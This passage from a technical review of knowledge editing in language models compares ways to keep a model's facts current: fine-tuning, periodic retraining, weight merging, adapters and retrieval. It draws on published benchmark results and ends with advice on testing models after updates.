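Only examples that train the model to keep its existing answers reduce interference directly. The evidence is strongest for unedited facts, and including them nearly doubled locality in the CounterFact experiment. They work best when they are similar to the edited facts if there are few edits, and when they cover a wide range of subjects if there are many. Ordinary text is better for keeping the model's writing fluent and for keeping a new fact out of unrelated answers.

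Rewordings of a fact and questions about it mainly make the fact easier for the model to use. They changed locality little in the same experiment, lowering it by 3 points on ZsRE and raising it by 3 on CounterFact. Varied wording can still reduce interference indirectly, because training on it changes the weights less than training on one repeated sentence.

A training set is most likely to add interference when it contains edits with similar keys that need opposite changes, or a large amount of text on one narrow subject with nothing to balance it. Protective examples are less likely to add interference, but they slow learning, so a training set with a larger share of them needs more passes over the edits.

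## What this means for keeping a model current

When a fact changes, whoever runs a model can write the change into the weights immediately, or collect changes and retrain on all of them. They can also merge the updated weights with the original ones, keep updates in separate adapters or memories, or leave the weights alone and look facts up when a question needs them. Each option avoids some interference but requires additional training, storage or time to answer a question.

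### Writing on arrival or retraining on everything

Writing each fact on arrival needs the least training, because the model trains on each fact only once. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF takes 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, averaged over 3,000 ZsRE facts. At that speed, 1,000 facts take 4.5 minutes, and the model can give each new answer almost immediately. Each fact has its training steps to itself, so other facts can't dilute its gradient, but later facts can still overwrite earlier ones, as happened to Qwen3-4B within twenty writes.

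Retraining on every changed fact so far prevents this overwriting. Yang and colleagues suggest starting a new run whenever an edit arrives, or saving edits up and training less often. They consider both practical but don't work out the cost. Suppose training takes $c$ seconds per fact and a new run starts after every $b$ edits. The runs then cover $b$ facts, $2b$ facts and so on, so the total time for $n$ edits is

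$$c\,(b + 2b + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n\,(n+b)}{2b}$$

The table gives the result for 1,000 edits at 0.27 seconds each.

| New run | Number of runs | Facts trained, counting repeats | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every edit | 1,000 | 500,500 | 37.5 hours |
| After every tenth edit | 100 | 50,500 | 3.8 hours |
| After every hundredth edit | 10 | 5,500 | 25 minutes |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 minutes |

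If the operator fine-tunes the model after every hundredth edit, an average of about 50 more edits will arrive before the model learns a new fact. The operator could put the pending facts in the prompt until then.

These times are rough because they assume running time grows in proportion to the number of facts. A run with few facts can't fill its batches and so takes longer per fact. Speed also depends on the facts and the software. LocFT-BF took 0.54 seconds per edit on facts from WikiBigEdit, but a version in another library took 0.04 seconds on ZsRE, which would cut the 37.5 hours to 5.6.

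The training text can make a bigger difference. If each fact needed 24 varied texts instead of one, as in the experiment with twenty invented facts, and each text took 0.27 seconds, the single run would take 1.8 hours and retraining after every edit would take 37.5 days.

News articles may need even more text. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a model the contents of 128 Japanese articles, using 200 paraphrases and 50 questions with answers for each article in each of seven rounds of training. Accuracy on questions about the articles rose from 2% to as much as 82%. They measured accuracy on samples of 100 questions, so the best score could be several points too high.

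It makes sense to start each fine-tuning run from the original model. If a footballer changes clubs twice, the training set then needs only the latest club, and the model never learns the one in between. But joint training doesn't protect facts outside the training set, so the set should also include unedited facts, which makes every run longer.

A faster compromise is to train on each new fact together with a sample of earlier ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* combines this kind of replay with a constraint on the gradients. Replaying ten earlier facts with each new one would take about 50 minutes for 1,000 edits, and the time would grow in proportion to the number of edits instead of its square. But each fact would be replayed less often as the number of facts grew.

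### Merging the updated weights with the original

Merging averages the updated and original weights, which undoes part of the update. In the two-key memory, the weight change $(1, -3)$ gave both facts the right output. Keeping 80% of that change gives outputs of +0.8 and −0.8 and reduces the expected squared disturbance to other facts to 64%. The merged model can still give an edit's new answer if that answer had a large enough lead over the old one. Merging can't repair an edit that a later one has overwritten. If the output for fact 1 is −0.44 instead of +1, keeping 80% of the change only moves it to −0.35.

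Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE. They trained on one fact at a time, for several steps or until its loss was low enough, and made several passes over the set. Then they merged the result with the original model and set the smallest weight changes to zero. Merging lowered reliability from 99.8% to 97.0% but raised the score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, from 24.4% to 33.0%. The original model scored 37.9% on LogiQA.

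Merging sometimes does more harm than this. On a set of false facts, it lowered reliability from 99.1% to 84.0%. Locality rose by 10 to 16 points on three other sets of facts but fell from 36.7% to 26.4% on ZsRE, even though merging should bring a model's answers closer to the original model's. The two ZsRE models may have differed in more than merging, because the unmerged one scores 79.0% on a set of Chinese exam questions in one of the paper's tables and 41.6% in another. This makes it hard to say how much general capability merging restored.

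Fu and colleagues also varied the number of passes, with at most 30 training steps per fact in total. This helps explain why joint training works. The scores are percentages, probably for merged models, since the row for three passes matches the merged model's results.

| Passes | Maximum steps per fact in each pass | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 15 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
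| 3 | 10 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 99.8 | 93.3 |

Returning to each fact just once produced three quarters of the reliability gain from thirty passes. The model could still train on a fact for 15 steps in a row, so most of the benefit seems to come from returning to each fact rather than from training on it only briefly each time. An operator who can't run many passes should therefore still run a second one.

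### Separate adapters and memories

If each fact has its own adapter and the system loads only the one relevant to a question, edits can't overwrite or conflict with one another. The scores for isolated edits then reflect what users would get, as long as the system selects the right adapter. If it selects the right one for 90% of questions and isolated edits work almost every time, users get the new answer about 90% of the time.

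Selecting the wrong adapter causes a different kind of interference. For example, the system might load the adapter that changed Michael Jordan's sport when asked about Magic Johnson. A question that depends on two changed facts needs both adapters, and their weight changes can conflict again when combined.

Separate adapters also take up space. At two bytes per weight, a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B needs 2.3 megabytes, so a thousand need 2.3 gigabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for the model itself.

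Storing many facts in one separate memory saves space, but the facts can interfere with one another. WISE, for instance, stores edits in a side memory and uses a router to choose between that memory and the original weights. When Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 WikiBigEdit facts, its reliability was 30.3%, far below LocFT-BF's, and each edit took 15 seconds. Keeping edits out of the original weights is evidently not enough to make them reliable.

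*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) proposes retrieving stored gradients much as other systems retrieve documents, so that the model can adapt without weight changes building up over a long stream of updates.

### Looking facts up

An operator can avoid interference between weight updates by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the weights unchanged. RAG stores information as text, searches for the entries closest to a question and adds them to the prompt. The operator can add new facts without training the model, but answering each question then requires a search and a longer prompt. The old answer also remains in the weights, and the model may give it instead of the one in the prompt.

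In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested how often this happens. They took 400 entities from YAGO, a large database of facts, and gave each one the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might get London's population and location. With the new facts about the entity in its prompt, Qwen3 4B gave the new answer to 87.3% of 1,072 questions. For the most popular quarter of the entities, the figure was only 77.8%, and some of the model's errors were the original answers.

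The researchers' own system, KARLA, trains the model to write a database query whenever it is about to state a fact, then inserts the result into the text. After the change to the database, KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, and 95.6% of the time for the most popular entities. It needed no further training, whereas models with LoRA adapters needed hundreds of update steps to approach acceptable accuracy. Hundreds of steps can still be a short training run, so the result shows that a lookup system is faster to update, not that weights can't hold the facts.

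KARLA also has drawbacks. Its model first needed training on 36,929 paragraphs with example queries, and it needs more training before it can use a relation outside the 99 in those paragraphs. The system has to work out which entity a name refers to, and it relies on the model's weights when the database has no answer. It doesn't yet combine several lookups to answer one question.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, went further with a system that copies stored answers word for word into the output. It searches a store of questions and answers, and copies the answer from the best match only if a small classifier classifies that match as trustworthy. They wrote 200 facts for each of two models, choosing questions the models had answered wrongly. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. Of 400 answers that had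 been right before, only one changed.

This was an easy test, because Lu and colleagues asked the new questions in the exact words they had stored. The 400 other questions were not chosen to resemble the stored ones, so they were unlikely to trigger a wrong match. Lu and colleagues expect more wrong matches as the store grows. The system took 45 milliseconds to begin an answer, compared with 32 for the model alone and 135 for ordinary RAG. Training it took about 1,800 GPU-hours, most of which went into other parts of the system. Adding a fact requires no training.

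LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), handles the old answer less rigidly. It selects the stored edits relevant to a question and makes the outdated answer less likely as the model generates its response.

Facts in a retrieval store also go out of date. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) points out that most retrieval methods assume a largely fixed collection and don't represent how knowledge changes over time. If the store lists both a footballer's old club and his new one, the search may return either. Deleting the old entry solves this, but the system can then no longer retrieve where he played last year. Keeping both entries with their dates would let it retrieve both his current club and his earlier one. Edited models usually have no such record of earlier facts.

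### Half a million real updates

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested several of these options on real changes. They built a dataset, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. It contains 506,035 questions and answers in eight time periods, including both recent events and corrections to older information.

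On Llama-2-7B, the closed-form editors ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to about that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

The other methods got through the whole stream. For RAG, Thede and colleagues stored the questions and answers and added the two closest matches to each prompt. For LoRA, they made ten passes over each period's facts but didn't return to earlier periods. In a third method, they merged the weights after each period, moving them only a quarter of the way towards the newly trained ones. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3-8B in percent. "Other style" means the question is written in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective.

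| Method | Original question | Reworded | Other style | Two facts combined | Similar facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| RAG | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

RAG was clearly the best at stating the new facts, and it at most doubled the time to answer. It did much worse on questions that required combining two facts, because the search found both facts for only about 10% of them. Accuracy on reworded questions about earlier periods also fell as the store grew and the search returned more irrelevant entries.

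Merging lagged behind ordinary LoRA training at first but overtook it after about 100,000 edits, and it caused little forgetting. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 48.8% before any update to 29.2% with LoRA alone, but rose to 61.8% with LoRA and merging. Moving the weights a quarter of the way should reduce the damage from curvature to about a sixteenth, which may explain why merging helped over many updates.

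The last column of the table is weak evidence about locality. It measures whether answers are correct, not whether they changed, and it rose by 11 points with merging. The model may have improved at the question format, which would hide any facts it lost. The scores also seem to give credit for partly correct answers, since the unedited models scored between 41% and 50% even though Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved.

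They didn't try retraining on all the facts collected so far. Doing this after each of the eight periods would mean training on 1.98 million facts, counting repeats, about four times as many as in one run over the final set. At 0.54 seconds per fact, this would take 12 days. At 0.03 seconds, the speed of the other library's version of LocFT-BF on WikiBigEdit facts, it would take 16.5 hours. Either would be feasible over five months, but it isn't clear that the model would learn so many facts. Yang and colleagues tested LocFT-BF on at most 100,000 facts. At that number, reliability was still nearly perfect, but the model had become worse at answering reworded questions.

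### When later fine-tuning erases the edits

Companies also fine-tune models for purposes unrelated to updating facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits survive such fine-tuning. They made between 100 and 10,000 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions.

LoRA training cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2-7B from 93.2% to 50.5% with ZsRE facts. For 10,000 edits with CounterFact facts, the rate fell from 87.4% to 37.9%. Full fine-tuning of the same model cut the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits from 86.0% to 22.7%, but for 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, it cut the rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by 38% of its original value after full fine-tuning and by 29% after LoRA. Models vary so much that these averages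 are of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular one.

A model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Checking only for the old answer would miss this loss.

Cheng and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that training only the layers the editor left unchanged helps to preserve edits. After they used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with facts from CounterFact, training only those layers lowered the edits' success rate from about 100% to 60%. When they trained all the layers, the rate was 91% in one table and 52% to 57% in another, so it isn't clear which choice does more damage. The edits seem to depend on how several layers work together, so changing the unedited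 layers can disable them.

It may be safer to fine-tune the model for its other purpose first and apply the edits last. This could also help the other task, because models edited beforehand usually gained less from fine-tuning, with lower scores in 122 of 144 comparisons. The edits might still harm the new skill, so both the edits and the skill need testing afterwards. If the operator has kept a list of the edits, redoing 1,000 of them takes 4.5 minutes at LocFT-BF's speed. The operator could also include the edits in the later training data, so that the model keeps training on them. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either approach, and their main results concern closed-form editors, so edits made by joint fine-tuning may be more or less durable.

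### What to test after every update

Anyone updating a model should test earlier edits as well as the newest ones, and report the scores by age. If only the older edits fail, later training has probably overwritten them, and another training pass over the full set should help. If the newest ones fail too, the model probably isn't learning them properly. A random sample of 400 edits is enough for a routine check, since it gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at 90% reliability. The test should require the model to write its whole answer and stop by itself, because teacher forcing can hide a failure.

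*Reworded questions* should include paraphrases and other forms of request, such as commands and lists, not just the original question with irrelevant text in front. The wordings should also differ from those in the training data, or a high score may only show that the model has memorized them.

The updater can test the consequences of a fact by asking questions that need it as one step, like the MQuAKE question about the prime minister's spouse. With retrieval, it helps to record separately whether the search found the necessary facts and whether the model used them correctly, because the two failures need different solutions.

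For *unrelated facts*, the edited model's answers should be compared with the unedited model's, not with those in a data set. Random facts alone are too easy, so the test should also include subjects that share the edited fact's old answer, other facts about the same subject, and facts with popular answers, which were the most vulnerable in the tests on FACTPROP.

Testing general capability requires more than short benchmark questions, which can miss the kind of repetitive writing that Gangadhar and Stratos found. Whoever updates the model should also compare some ordinary passages it writes after the update with ones it wrote before.
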